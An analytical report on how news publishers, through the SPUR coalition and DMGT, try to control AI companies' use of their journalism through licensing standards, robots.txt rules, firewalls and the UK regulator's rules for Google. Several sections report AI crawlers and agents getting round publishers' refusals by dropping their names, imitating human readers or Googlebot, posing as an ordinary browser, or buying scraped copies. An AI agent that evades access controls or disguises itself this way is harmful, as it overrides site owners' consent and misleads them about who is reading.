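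A standards group can still break the law if its members pressure other companies to keep non-compliant products off the market. A joint refusal to supply AI companies could cause similar trouble. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* describes the hope that dozens of publishers acting together on blocking as well as standards might force AI companies to accept terms that no single publisher could. Publishers are probably safe if each reads the same research and decides for itself to block a crawler, but an agreement to block until OpenAI pays starts to look like a boycott. Coordinated blocking would put the most pressure on AI companies, but it is also one of the riskiest tactics for SPUR to organise.

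If Google breached a CMA requirement on payment terms, the regulator could settle the price by asking Google and one or more publishers for final offers and choosing between them. No such arrangement exists for most of the other AI companies that SPUR wants to influence.

### Whether working together brings leverage

Meredith said that publishers can gain the leverage they need only by collaborating. That is too strong when it comes to money, because Le Monde, the Guardian and the Financial Times each negotiated payment from AI companies on their own. It is more plausible for usage data. Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, says early agreements like it were not built around such data.

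An AI company has to build software before it can report how it uses articles, and it has little reason to do that for one newspaper. If 80 organisations ask for the same report in the same format, the company can build the software once for all of them, and refusing would mean turning them all down. Each additional publisher therefore gives AI companies slightly more reason to adopt the standard.

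The standard can't compel anyone by itself. Under SPUR's draft rules from June for applying it, the requirement to report has to be written into a licence. The pressure therefore depends on how many publishers include that requirement in their licences and how badly AI companies need the licences.

The second of these is the weak point. Buttle predicts that an AI company that won't send usage data will be unlikely to get the most valuable content on the internet, but he also says that AI companies use publishers' work whether or not they have a deal. If that remains true, a company can refuse the reporting clause, go without the licence and still use the articles. SPUR's leverage therefore depends on publishers getting better at blocking, or on courts making unlicensed use expensive.

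#### Who pays and who benefits

Publishers outside SPUR can use its standard for free, and if AI companies adopt it, they get the usage data without paying for membership. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and some invented numbers show how it affects the decision to join. Suppose reliable usage data would be worth £5m a year to DMGT, and that DMGT's joining raises the chance of getting it by two percentage points. Membership is then worth £100,000 a year to DMGT. For a local news site, the same data might be worth £20,000 a year, and its joining might raise the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, which makes membership worth £2 a year.

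A large publisher can therefore have good reason to pay even though others benefit for free, while a small one has almost none. SPUR's tiers fit this quite well, since small organisations pay a nominal fee and those with more at stake pay more. SPUR also keeps some benefits for members, such as the security research and the board seats, which gives publishers a further reason to pay.

Members can also settle separately. In 2023 Barry Diller's company IAC tried to organise American publishers to negotiate jointly with technology companies. The New York Times decided to stay out, which made separate deals more likely, according to Semafor's *New York Times drops out of AI coalition* (2023). One of Semafor's sources said the paper had discussed joining but never committed, so the headline's "drops out" may be a bit strong. The Associated Press had by then licensed its archive to OpenAI.

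Both organisations are now in SPUR, which doesn't ask them to turn down money. A separate deal would have weakened Diller's group, but it can help SPUR if the contract requires reports in the common format. The danger for SPUR is that a member accepts a lucrative deal without that clause, which it has no evident power to stop. In Digiday's *The coalition of the willing (and unable)*, Amanda Martin, an executive at the advertising company Mediavine, said of an earlier American effort that industry bodies can't dictate members' commercial decisions, though they can build support for a standard. The next licences that SPUR's board members sign will be a better test of its influence than its membership count.

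#### The evidence so far

By July, three companies that connect publishers with AI developers (TollBit, Redpine and Monetization OS) had told SPUR they planned to build the standard into their products. Microsoft had attended a feedback workshop in London. Langer found that no leading AI developer had committed to sending reports. In August SPUR was in discussions with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which shows little more than that they thought SPUR worth talking to.

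Denmark is the best available test of whether publishers gain by negotiating together, and the results are mixed. Almost the whole Danish industry negotiates as one, which goes much further than SPUR. The publishers have interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in search results, where EU law gives press publishers a specific right. They have no similarly settled right over AI training, and they have had no deal with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, DPCMO's chief executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, in the case of Gemini, don't dispute having trained on Danish content but won't pay for it. Denmark is a small market, and an AI company would miss the combined output of SPUR's members more. Still, the Danish case suggests that negotiating together works best when publishers already have a clear legal right to bargain with.

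British and American publishers also have a poor record with alliances. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that their joint advertising ventures became one of dozens of sales channels. He thinks SPUR has a better chance because it focuses on permission instead of price, and because it involves lawyers, editors and chief executives, whereas advertising technologists led the earlier ventures.

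De Zanche's point about permission seems right, because rival publishers can more easily keep to a rule that AI companies must ask first than to a common price. But it doesn't explain how publishers would make the companies ask.

### Le Monde's objection

Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, argued at the Marseille congress in June against joining SPUR. His paper already had three deals, which Langer describes as guaranteeing minimum payments, and it expected to sign more. He did not see what SPUR would add and did not want to pay fees to sit in the "passenger seat". He also thought collective action could make a publisher less agile and less powerful by diluting responsibility.

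Buttle debated this with Dreyfus on stage in Marseille and made three points in reply to Langer. He said OpenAI made the Le Monde deal to reduce its legal risk by paying a publisher that might otherwise sue. He said the deal gave only an illusion of control, because OpenAI would use the content anyway. He added that a publisher could take the money and still support common standards, as the Guardian and the Financial Times do.

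Buttle may well be right that OpenAI paid Le Monde to avoid a lawsuit, but that doesn't make it a bad deal for Le Monde, which still gets the money. That motive would suggest that a single publisher with a credible legal claim has some leverage of its own.

His remark about control is a fair warning against expecting too much from a contract. But it applies to SPUR as well, since a reporting standard doesn't stop an AI company from taking articles either. The Guardian and the Financial Times show that a publisher can do both, but they don't settle Dreyfus's question of why that would be useful. Langer treats the Associated Press's decision to join as a strong endorsement, because licensing is its core business. The decision is some evidence that an experienced seller sees a use for common data, though joining may have cost the agency little compared with what it earns from licences.

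A better answer is that when Le Monde's contracts run out, it will need to show how much AI systems used its journalism in order to ask for more money, and a common standard could supply the figures. Dreyfus could reasonably reply that the standard is open source and that he can ask for those figures without paying SPUR anything. He has the stronger argument on whether Le Monde needs to be a member, but if every publisher reasoned as he does, there would be no standard for Le Monde to use.

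His objection applies less to DMGT, which has a say in SPUR's decisions as a board member. DMGT also has more reason to want better terms if it has no guaranteed payments from a large AI company to protect.

### Why DMGT joined in November

DMGT has not said why it joined almost nine months after SPUR's launch, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that joining had become less risky. In February, SPUR consisted of five British organisations and had published an open letter. By November it had released a standard and had about 80 members, including the New York Times. A publisher unsure whether SPUR would last could learn a lot by waiting and lose little.

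Regulation may also have influenced the decision. In June the CMA imposed its publisher rule on Google but did not make Google pay for content, saying it would bring forward further measures on a fair exchange of value if needed. DMGT had been pressing for payment, so it had some reason to look for other ways to get it while it waited. The June reorganisation could have delayed the decision, though nothing links the two directly.

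By waiting, DMGT missed the chance to help shape the first version of the standard as a board member. Public comments closed on 24 July. But SPUR had yet to win over the large AI companies, and what they should pay for was still undecided. Those issues may matter more than the file format to a company that mainly wants to be paid.

### DMGT's stake in ProRata

DMGT's investment in ProRata gives it an interest that most SPUR members don't share. ProRata's technology estimates how much each publisher contributed to an AI answer, and in 2024 the company planned to license it to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A standard whose definition of use suited ProRata's methods could make the company more valuable. The Financial Times reported that DMG Media's investment valued ProRata at about $130m. It is not clear whether DMGT still holds the stake.

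Counting DMGT, five of the nine organisations on SPUR's board when it joined have had ties to ProRata. In 2024, ProRata named the Guardian, Sky News and Mediahuis as partners, and the Financial Times had already signed a content-sharing deal with it. The chief executive of the Atlantic, which joined SPUR in October, had taken a seat on ProRata's board.

None of this shows that anyone has shaped the standard to favour ProRata. Publishers might have backed both ProRata and SPUR because they want payment for each use. The concern would be greater if ProRata helped draft the standard, because a company could then help write rules for a market it sells into while one of its investors sat on the board overseeing them.

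Standards bodies commonly handle conflicts of interest by requiring participants to declare their interests and, in some cases, withdraw from decisions. SPUR does not appear to have published any such rules. Its stated membership test, that an organisation's primary activity should be original journalism, does not cover outside investments.

An early Columbia Journalism Review commentary, *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), raised the related question of whether SPUR should admit the Washington Post, given that its owner, Jeff Bezos, owes part of his wealth to the AI economy. The commentary's author is a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group. DMGT's stake is tiny by comparison with Bezos's. A public register of members' interests in AI companies would cover both cases and cost SPUR very little.

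## Telling AI systems what they may use, and blocking those that ignore it

SPUR can write standards, but each publisher has to protect its own websites. For DMGT, this means listing in robots.txt which crawlers it accepts and refuses, attaching licence terms that software can read, and blocking visitors that ignore its rules.

### Rules for named crawlers

A publisher writes its robots.txt rules in groups, usually one for each crawler. This invented file (not the Mail's own) admits the crawler behind ChatGPT's search results and refuses the one that gathers OpenAI's training data:

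```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. OpenAI treats the two settings independently, so a newspaper with this file could still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. If a site admits both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes, and the publisher then can't tell from the name in its server log what the copy was for.

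Meta has a separate crawler for its assistant's search results, but its Meta-ExternalAgent both collects training text and indexes pages to improve products. A publisher can't use robots.txt to let Meta-ExternalAgent do one but not the other.

A list of blocked crawlers also goes out of date. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that two Meta crawlers made more than half of the AI agent requests on its network in the second quarter of 2026. Websites still blocked OpenAI's GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, according to Search Engine Journal's *Everyone Is Negotiating With Google While Meta Reads The Web For Free*. DataDome sees only its own customers' traffic, but the mismatch is plausible because many publishers wrote their lists in 2023, when OpenAI was the obvious company to block.

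On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a shared rule against training. A publisher writes it as an ordinary group, with `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name, and can exempt particular folders. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that a general rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count. A site that already refuses every crawler therefore has to add the new group too. The shared rule covers what a company does with a page after fetching it, which the publisher can't see. It doesn't stop anyone from fetching the page.

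None of the four fully applies the rule yet. Anthropic has started work on it, Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, Google is aiming for that year and OpenAI has given no date, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. The rule doesn't affect text they have already collected. Google will also treat it as a refusal under Google-Extended, its existing control, unless the site sets that control separately. Google-Extended covers grounding in the Gemini app as well as training, so a newspaper that wanted to refuse only training could lose its links in Gemini's answers. The shared rule saves publishers work, but with Google it doesn't separate training from grounding, which DMGT might well want to sell at different prices.

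### Licence terms that software can read

A publisher may want to give AI companies a more detailed answer than yes or no, such as "yes, for a fee". Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the format that the RSL Collective uses, is one attempt to make this possible. The publisher adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a licence file, which lists the uses the publisher permits and the payment or other conditions it requires. Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) quotes an attribution-only licence from an early draft of RSL, under which anyone could reuse a site's content for free if they gave visible credit and a working link. DMGT could publish terms in this format without joining the collective.

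A publisher can use an RSL file to set a price for the hospital report, but the file can't force a company to pay if its crawler ignores it. The file might still help the publisher in court, because an AI company could not easily argue that the publisher had never offered a licence.

RSL also competes with Cloudflare's Content Signals, the shared training rule and a separate Microsoft setting for grounding. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), written before the shared rule appeared, argues that the lack of a common vocabulary for such signals is becoming a structural risk. The new rule already has this problem. The draft defines training as changing a generative model's parameters, which would include fine-tuning, but OpenAI has promised to honour the rule for "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower. If OpenAI reads that phrase as excluding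 fine-tuning, a newspaper could refuse training and still have its best-edited articles used for fine-tuning.

### Refusing requests at the network

Most large websites use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that keeps copies of their pages on servers near readers. Requests reach these servers before they reach the publisher, so this is a convenient place to block the ones the publisher doesn't allow. The network's firewall compares each request with the publisher's rules and can return an error message instead of the article.

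The simplest check is the name the visitor gives. That name can be false, so the firewall can also check whether the request comes from an internet address published by the crawler's owner. OpenAI publishes these addresses for its crawlers. The firewall can also look at behaviour, such as how many pages the visitor opens in a minute.

Since 15 September, Cloudflare has blocked training and agent crawlers, but not search crawlers, by default on pages with advertising for sites that newly join its network. About a fifth of the web runs through Cloudflare. Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media, argues in Digiday's *Declared ‘good bots,’ mixed-use crawlers, gray scrapers* that crawling would become more expensive even if only a fraction of those sites kept the default. DMGT presumably sets its own rules, so it would benefit only indirectly.

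Some of Cloudflare's controls are still only requests. When a site uses Cloudflare's setting against AI training, Google, Apple and Microsoft's crawlers can keep indexing the site for search, according to Medianews' *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI*. For Google, the setting adds a rule to robots.txt that disallows Google-Extended, and Google then has to respect that rule.

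A firewall also has to recognise the visitor. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, Jon Roberts, chief innovation officer at the American publisher People Inc., says that when his company blocks a named crawler, the crawler returns without a name. It then imitates a person, then Google's crawler, and finally arrives through ordinary people's home internet connections. People Inc. lets in 38 bots a day and blocks tens of millions of requests.

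The Financial Times saw one account try to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses. That averages fewer than two articles per address, so a limit on articles per address would have caught almost nothing. The paper could still see that the requests all used one account, but it would not have had that clue on pages that anyone can read without logging in.

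Reach's chief executive said scrapers had succeeded more than 100 million times in six months. That count can include only visits Reach recognised, at the time or later, so the true number could be higher.

Publishers now want the law to make bots identify themselves. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, made the case to Congress in September for a Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, and on 15 October a group including the Financial Times and Condé Nast asked the British government to back a similar bill. Such a law could work quite well against large AI companies, which have offices and reputations to protect, but it would probably do less about anonymous scrapers that already work hard to hide.

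### Copies from somewhere else

Even if the Mail could keep every unwanted crawler off its website, it would protect only the copies there. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes free copies of billions of web pages, and AI developers have used them to train many models. If the Mail refused GPTBot but admitted Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, the hospital report could still end up in a training set. DMGT can also refuse CCBot, but the refusal would apply only to future visits.

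Commercial suppliers are harder to deal with because a publisher may not know who they are. In June 2024, Wired magazine found that a machine it linked to the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring Wired's robots.txt file. According to Engadget's *AI companies are reportedly still scraping websites*, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the crawler belonged to an outside supplier. Asked whether Perplexity had told the supplier to stop scraping Wired, he replied only that "it's complicated".

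An AI company that buys articles in this way can truthfully say that its own crawlers obey robots.txt. SPUR has adopted a common position on behalf of its members that AI companies should not use third parties to get round a publisher's restrictions. A publisher would still have to find out about the purchase, and a licence that requires usage reports would bind only the companies that had signed it.

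### Whether a fetch for a user is the user's own visit

The main current dispute is about user-triggered fetchers, whose visits the AI companies treat as the user's own. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User for this reason. It removed earlier wording that covered ChatGPT-User along with its other crawlers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

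In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly refused it, according to a TollBit figure reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. TollBit has a commercial interest in the subject.

The companies' argument has some merit. Website owners adopted robots.txt to manage programs that crawl the web on their own, and nobody expects an ordinary browser to check it before opening a page for a reader. Asking an assistant to open one particular article is fairly similar to using a browser.

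The argument is much weaker when the assistant fetches pages on a schedule. Buttle tried this with Dots, OpenAI's new personal assistant, and described the result in Press Gazette's *Publishers need to fight back following launch of Muse and Dots*. With a single prompt, he set up a briefing that scrapes the home pages of the BBC and the Telegraph every day without any further request from him, though both sites block OpenAI's fetchers.

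Meta says in its documentation that its fetcher, Meta-ExternalFetcher, may bypass robots.txt because it acts at a user's request. But Meta also lists evaluating and improving its AI agents among the fetcher's functions, which serves Meta's own purpose regardless of what the user asked for.

Buttle's commercial objection applies even when an assistant fetches a single article. A reader who gets the assistant's summary of the hospital report misses the advertisements and subscription offers they would see on the Mail's own page.

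#### SPUR's letter

In a December letter, SPUR asked Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity whether they would respect publishers' controls and when they would make any changes, or why they meant to carry on as before. DMGT was on SPUR's board by then. Press Gazette reported the letter around 2 December and quoted no reply from the companies. SPUR said it would look to protect its members' rights if needed. It doesn't own the articles, so a copyright claim would probably have to come from a member such as DMGT.

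SPUR wants AI systems that retrieve content to identify themselves as automated and name their operators. Its common position is also that any machine-enabled use of content, including translating and reformatting, must respect the controls a publisher sets. Read literally, this rule would let a publisher forbid a browser to translate the hospital report for a foreign reader, or forbid a blind person's software to read it aloud. SPUR surely wants neither, but the rule's breadth makes it easier for AI companies to dismiss.

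Buttle's own test has the same problem. He thinks publishers should have a say whenever a system does more than show a person the page in a browser as it was published. A rule covering scheduled fetches and summaries that replace the page would be easier to defend.

Anthropic says its fetcher, Claude-User, honours robots.txt, which suggests the other companies could do the same. This may not restrict Anthropic much, since TollBit found that only 9% of European sites refused Claude-User, though 26% of North American sites did. Publishers have some reason to check Anthropic's promise against their logs, because Business Insider reported in 2024, according to Engadget, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both bypassing robots.txt after saying they respected it.

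Buttle assumes that the other developers ignore opt-outs because they fear giving rivals an advantage. If he is right, they may find it easier to change together than one at a time, so a letter to all five is a sensible way to ask.

### Muse and the Amazon case

The demand that AI systems identify themselves matters most for Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, and Buttle wrote about its rollout, presumably in Britain, in late November. Muse opens web pages on Meta's computers in a headless browser, a real browser that runs without a screen. Meta's engineers acknowledge that its visits will appear to websites as the user's own activity, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*.

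Buttle complains that publishers can't tell Muse from a human reader "without expensive technology". Fingerprint, which sells such technology, says in *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic* that it can recognise Muse even though Muse gives no verifiable identity. Publishers that pay for the technology can therefore probably detect Muse until Meta changes how it behaves.

Publishers can also lose advertising because of undeclared visitors. Digital Content Next, an American publishers' group, told a US court that advertisers pay to reach humans, and that the website Salon had lost a mid-sized advertiser worried about non-human visitors. Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* describes this submission, which supported Amazon in the most important case so far on AI agents' access to websites.

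Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said the assistant passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. The lawsuit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban.

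The judges found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that this finding depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's computer then contacts Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

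On 10 September, the appeals court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon lost a temporary ban, but the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to continue, so Press Gazette overstated the outcome when it wrote in December that Amazon had lost the lawsuit.

The ruling is of limited help to AI companies in disputes with newspapers. Muse's browser runs on Meta's machines, and the judges said the result might be different for an agent that communicated more directly with a website's servers. They didn't rule on copyright, which is probably a newspaper's most natural claim, and an American ruling doesn't bind a British court. But the ruling gives AI companies a reason to route requests for pages through the user's own device, where the anti-hacking law is less of a threat and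 publishers would find the requests harder to spot.

In a footnote, the judges also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). DMGT could write a similar ban on AI agents into its subscription terms, but it would then have to enforce the ban against its own paying readers.

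### What blocking costs a publisher

Blocking may also reduce a publisher's traffic. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman used a main sample of 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which began blocking AI crawlers at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared each site's traffic after it began blocking with traffic at sites that had not yet started or never did. Within six weeks, the blocking sites had about 7% fewer visits than expected from that comparison.

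Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates of the fall in traffic, between 6.5% and 7.4%. For the source that recorded only human browsing, the uncertainty range ran from a 15% fall to a 2% rise, so there may have been no effect on human visits.

A 7% loss would be more than twice the share of total traffic the Mail appears to be losing to AI Overviews. But there is good reason to doubt the Mail would lose that much, because the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and Zhao and Berman found no fall among news sites ranked 101st to 500th.

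Zhao and Berman's explanation is also a bit hard to believe. They suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler can't change a model that a company has already trained, and new models take months to develop. It is hard to see how this effect could have reduced a newspaper's visits by 7% within six weeks.

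Still, the fall seems unlikely to be due to chance. When Zhao and Berman gave the blocking sites random start dates for the block and repeated the analysis 50 times, they never got a fall as large as the real one. Nineteen of the 24 sites made no other changes to robots.txt around then, which rules out some other explanations but not, for example, a new subscription campaign.

The study's main data stop before May 2024, when AI systems sent publishers very few readers. A newspaper that refuses OAI-SearchBot today disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from simple navigational links, so it may well lose more readers than it would have then. Refusing GPTBot alone should lose it very few. Because robots.txt works folder by folder, DMGT could test this on its own websites by refusing a search crawler in some randomly chosen sections for a few months and comparing their visits with those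 to the other sections.

### Meta's terms for business accounts

In October 2026 Meta announced terms that could make a publisher's refusal almost irrelevant. According to Brooker's *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* (2026), they would let Meta scrape and reuse content from any publisher that uses Facebook or Instagram, even if the publisher never posted it there. Infobae's *Los sitios web podrán prohibir en un solo paso* (2026) says the terms cover websites associated with business accounts.

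Under such terms, the Mail could refuse Meta-ExternalAgent in robots.txt and still give Meta permission by keeping its Facebook page. The shared training rule might not help even if Meta adopted it, because the draft lets private agreements override it. A firewall could block the Meta crawlers it recognised, but if others got through, Meta could answer a copyright claim by saying that the publisher had agreed.

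A publisher that rejected the terms would have to leave both platforms. The Norwegian local paper Fjell-Ljom announced that it was leaving, but a publisher with a large Facebook audience would lose much more by doing so.

After a backlash from publishers, Meta moved the deadline from 30 October to 20 November. Norwegian media companies won an initial court ruling that the terms must go through a legal review before they take effect. In Britain the CMA began investigating whether the terms could "unfairly harm" news publishers. Theo Bamber, who in April replaced Meredith as chief executive of the News Media Association, said the delay was "not a solution". He asked the government to publicly support the CMA in using its powers over the largest technology companies to challenge the terms.

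## Getting Google to separate search from AI through the UK regulator

OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, but for a long time Google gave publishers no equivalent choice over AI Overviews. Its main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for ordinary results and for Overviews on the same visit, so a newspaper that blocked it would have disappeared from both.

Google did offer two narrower controls. Google-Extended is a label in robots.txt, not a separate crawler, that tells Google how it may use pages Googlebot has collected. It covers training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI (Google's service for software developers), and it doesn't affect Search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. AI Overviews are part of Search, so a newspaper that refused Google-Extended still appeared in them.

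The other control, nosnippet, is a tag in a page's code that tells Google not to show text from the page. It keeps the text out of AI Overviews but also removes the description under the ordinary search link. With this tag, the hospital report would have appeared as only a headline, while rival reports had full descriptions. Publishers therefore could not refuse AI Overviews without putting their search traffic at risk.

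### How the CMA can bind Google

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write rules for a single company once it finds that the company has strategic market status, which requires substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, having found that Google handles more than 90% of British searches. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, as News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) explains. It isn't a finding of wrongdoing and doesn't by itself oblige Google to change anything.

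The CMA can then impose conduct requirements. Each must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and be one of the types listed in the act. It must also be proportionate, so if two requirements would work equally well, the CMA should choose the less burdensome one. The CMA consulted on a draft requirement for publishers' content on 28 January 2026 and imposed the final version on 3 June.

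If the CMA suspects a breach, it can demand information, commission a report from an outside expert and open an investigation. If it finds one, it can order Google to comply and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The act also has a last resort for disputes about price, called the final offer mechanism. Before using it, the CMA would have to impose a requirement on fair payment terms, find that Google had broken it and order Google to put that right. If Google disobeyed the order and the CMA's other powers couldn't solve the problem within a reasonable time, the CMA could ask both sides for final offers and would have to choose one of them rather than set a compromise price.

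This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. Suppose DMGT asked for £30m a year, Google offered £1m and the CMA thought about £10m was fair. Google's offer would be closer, so DMGT would have done better to ask for £15m. But the CMA hasn't taken the first step towards using the mechanism, because its June requirement doesn't cover payment.

### What DMG Media asked for

DMG Media, DMGT's news arm, replied to the draft on 25 February in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*. It supported the CMA's aim but thought the draft would be ineffective.

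It wanted Google to get a publisher's consent before using its content in AI services. Google could ask through a banner in Search Console, much as websites ask readers for consent under data protection law. Under an opt-out, Google can use the work of any publisher that doesn't notice the setting or get round to changing it.

DMG Media also wanted separate choices for training, fine-tuning and grounding. The draft gave publishers control over grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but none over training the models behind them. DMG Media feared that if a publisher refused grounding, Google could instead fine-tune its models on the same articles so often that it no longer needed to look them up. This would be a poor substitute today, because models reproduce individual facts less reliably from their parameters than from text they are given. Its stronger argument was that fine-tuning can teach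 a model a newspaper's style and editorial judgement, which the model retains after the articles are out of date.

It asked for a separate choice for each product because AI Overviews and AI Mode send readers to publishers at different rates. If one setting covered both, a newspaper that needed to stay in AI Overviews would have to supply its content to AI Mode as well.

Besides data on clicks, it requested data on which articles Google used, when, for what purpose and in which product, including cases where an answer drew on an article without linking to it. SPUR's usage reports are meant to supply similar data.

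DMG Media also made a request about the paid interfaces through which other companies' software can obtain Google's search results. It said AI developers could use them to get ranked links, extracts and summaries to ground their models' answers. An AI company could therefore still get the Mail's material through Google even if the Mail blocked its crawlers. DMG Media wanted publishers to have the same controls over these sales as over Google's own AI products.

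### The dispute over separate crawlers

DMG Media's most far-reaching proposal was for Google to use different crawlers for search, grounding, fine-tuning and training. The Mail could then admit the search crawler and block the others at its firewall, without relying on a setting inside Google's systems. Or it could charge them through services such as Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl. It could also see in real time, from its own server logs, how often each crawler visited.

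Google estimated that separate crawlers would cost it over £150m a year, compared with £3.5m for the CMA's proposal. DMG Media replied that Google already operates at least 24 crawlers, so it should be able to run another. It added that most other AI companies use separate crawlers, which suggests the arrangement is efficient for a company that isn't exploiting a dominant search engine.

The count of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the 24 are user-triggered fetchers, which don't crawl the web. The CMA also pointed out that Google's other crawlers are much smaller than Googlebot. It cited May 2025 figures in which Googlebot made about 50% of all web crawls, Google's image crawler 3.3% and the rest of its crawlers 4.3%. A second crawler covering the whole web would cost far more than another small one.

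DMG Media argued that total crawling might even fall, because many publishers would block the AI crawler. The CMA thought the extra load on websites would be small for each publisher but large across all the sites in Google's index. It treated Google's estimate only as a broad guide to the difference in cost.

The CMA chose between the two remedies on cost because it judged them about equally effective. If separate crawlers worked better, it could have justified a higher cost. DMG Media thought they would work better because Google would never collect pages for AI that publishers had refused to share, and so could not misuse them later. But Google's search crawler would still collect those pages, and Google could pass the copies to its AI systems internally, so the CMA was right that someone would have to check Google's systems under either remedy.

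DMG Media's argument about bargaining was stronger. A publisher that can itself block crawlers or charge them for access depends less on Google's goodwill. The logs would still only count crawler visits, without showing how often the publisher's content was used.

### What the CMA granted, refused and deferred

The CMA's final decision gave DMG Media more control than its draft did, but rejected most of the company's requests for finer choices and closer checks.

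| DMG Media's request | Decision of 3 June 2026 | The CMA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before use (opt-in) | Refused; publishers have to opt out | The rule addresses Google's market position, while the government is working separately on copyright |
| Control over training and fine-tuning for AI search features | Granted | Without it, Google could get round a refusal of grounding |
| Separate choices for training, fine-tuning and grounding | Refused as a requirement | More complexity, and no evidence that publishers need them |
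| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Refused | The same |
| Separate crawlers | Refused | Better controls would be comparably effective and cheaper |
| Records of when and why Google used each article | Refused | Publishers can decide whether to opt out without them |
| Impressions and clicks for each AI product | Partly granted, as combined figures | Combined figures are enough for that decision |
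| Limits on search interfaces sold to other AI companies | Not granted | None given |
| A ban on open datasets that don't meet UK copyright standards | Refused | These datasets are available to anyone |
| Independent audit of compliance reports | Refused | Google's reports and the CMA's own powers are enough |
| A payment rule now | Deferred | The CMA wants to see what the controls achieve first |

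The CMA also barred Google from punishing publishers that opt out. Google can't lower their ranking, display their ordinary results differently, or retaliate by lowering their ranking in other countries. It must offer the grounding control for individual folders and pages as well as whole sites, which helps a newspaper with some exclusive reporting and many stories readers can find elsewhere.

DMG Media's clearest success was on fine-tuning, although other publishers had also asked for control over it. Google had argued that this could worsen search rankings and hold back innovation. In later talks with the CMA, Google confirmed that when publishers refuse, it could keep their articles out of future fine-tuning of the models used only for AI search features. It doesn't have to remove articles it has already used.

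In practice, publishers can now partly separate grounding from training. Google's new opt-out covers grounding in AI search, and Google-Extended now limits training of the models behind AI search. DMGT could therefore stay in AI Overviews while refusing training, but it would lose its place in Gemini's answers.

Google objected to separating grounding from training because publishers could keep the traffic from grounding while withholding the training data that makes AI products possible, which it called free-riding. A publisher could answer that the two uses have different values, and that Google can offer to pay for training if it needs the articles.

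The CMA dropped its own proposal for an independent audit at the start. Google must instead report every six months for the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The reports must include data on how many publishers use each control, which DMG Media had wanted. But publishers still have few ways to check compliance themselves. The Mail can see whether an Overview links to one of its articles, but not whether a model has trained on it.

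The rule on datasets bars Google from paying a supplier to crawl a site that has opted out, but Google may still obtain the same articles from an open dataset such as Common Crawl.

The requirement also applies only to AI output that Google shows to users in the UK. It protects publishers from any country, but it doesn't cover what Google shows American readers. This matters to DMGT because the Mail has a large audience in the United States.

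### Google's opt-out, and why publishers hesitate to use it

Google told the CMA in March that it was developing an opt-out. It began testing one with some UK sites on 3 June, the day of the decision, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that Google made the opt-out available to all websites worldwide on 31 August. The CMA did not require Google to offer it outside Britain, so Google could presumably withdraw it there.

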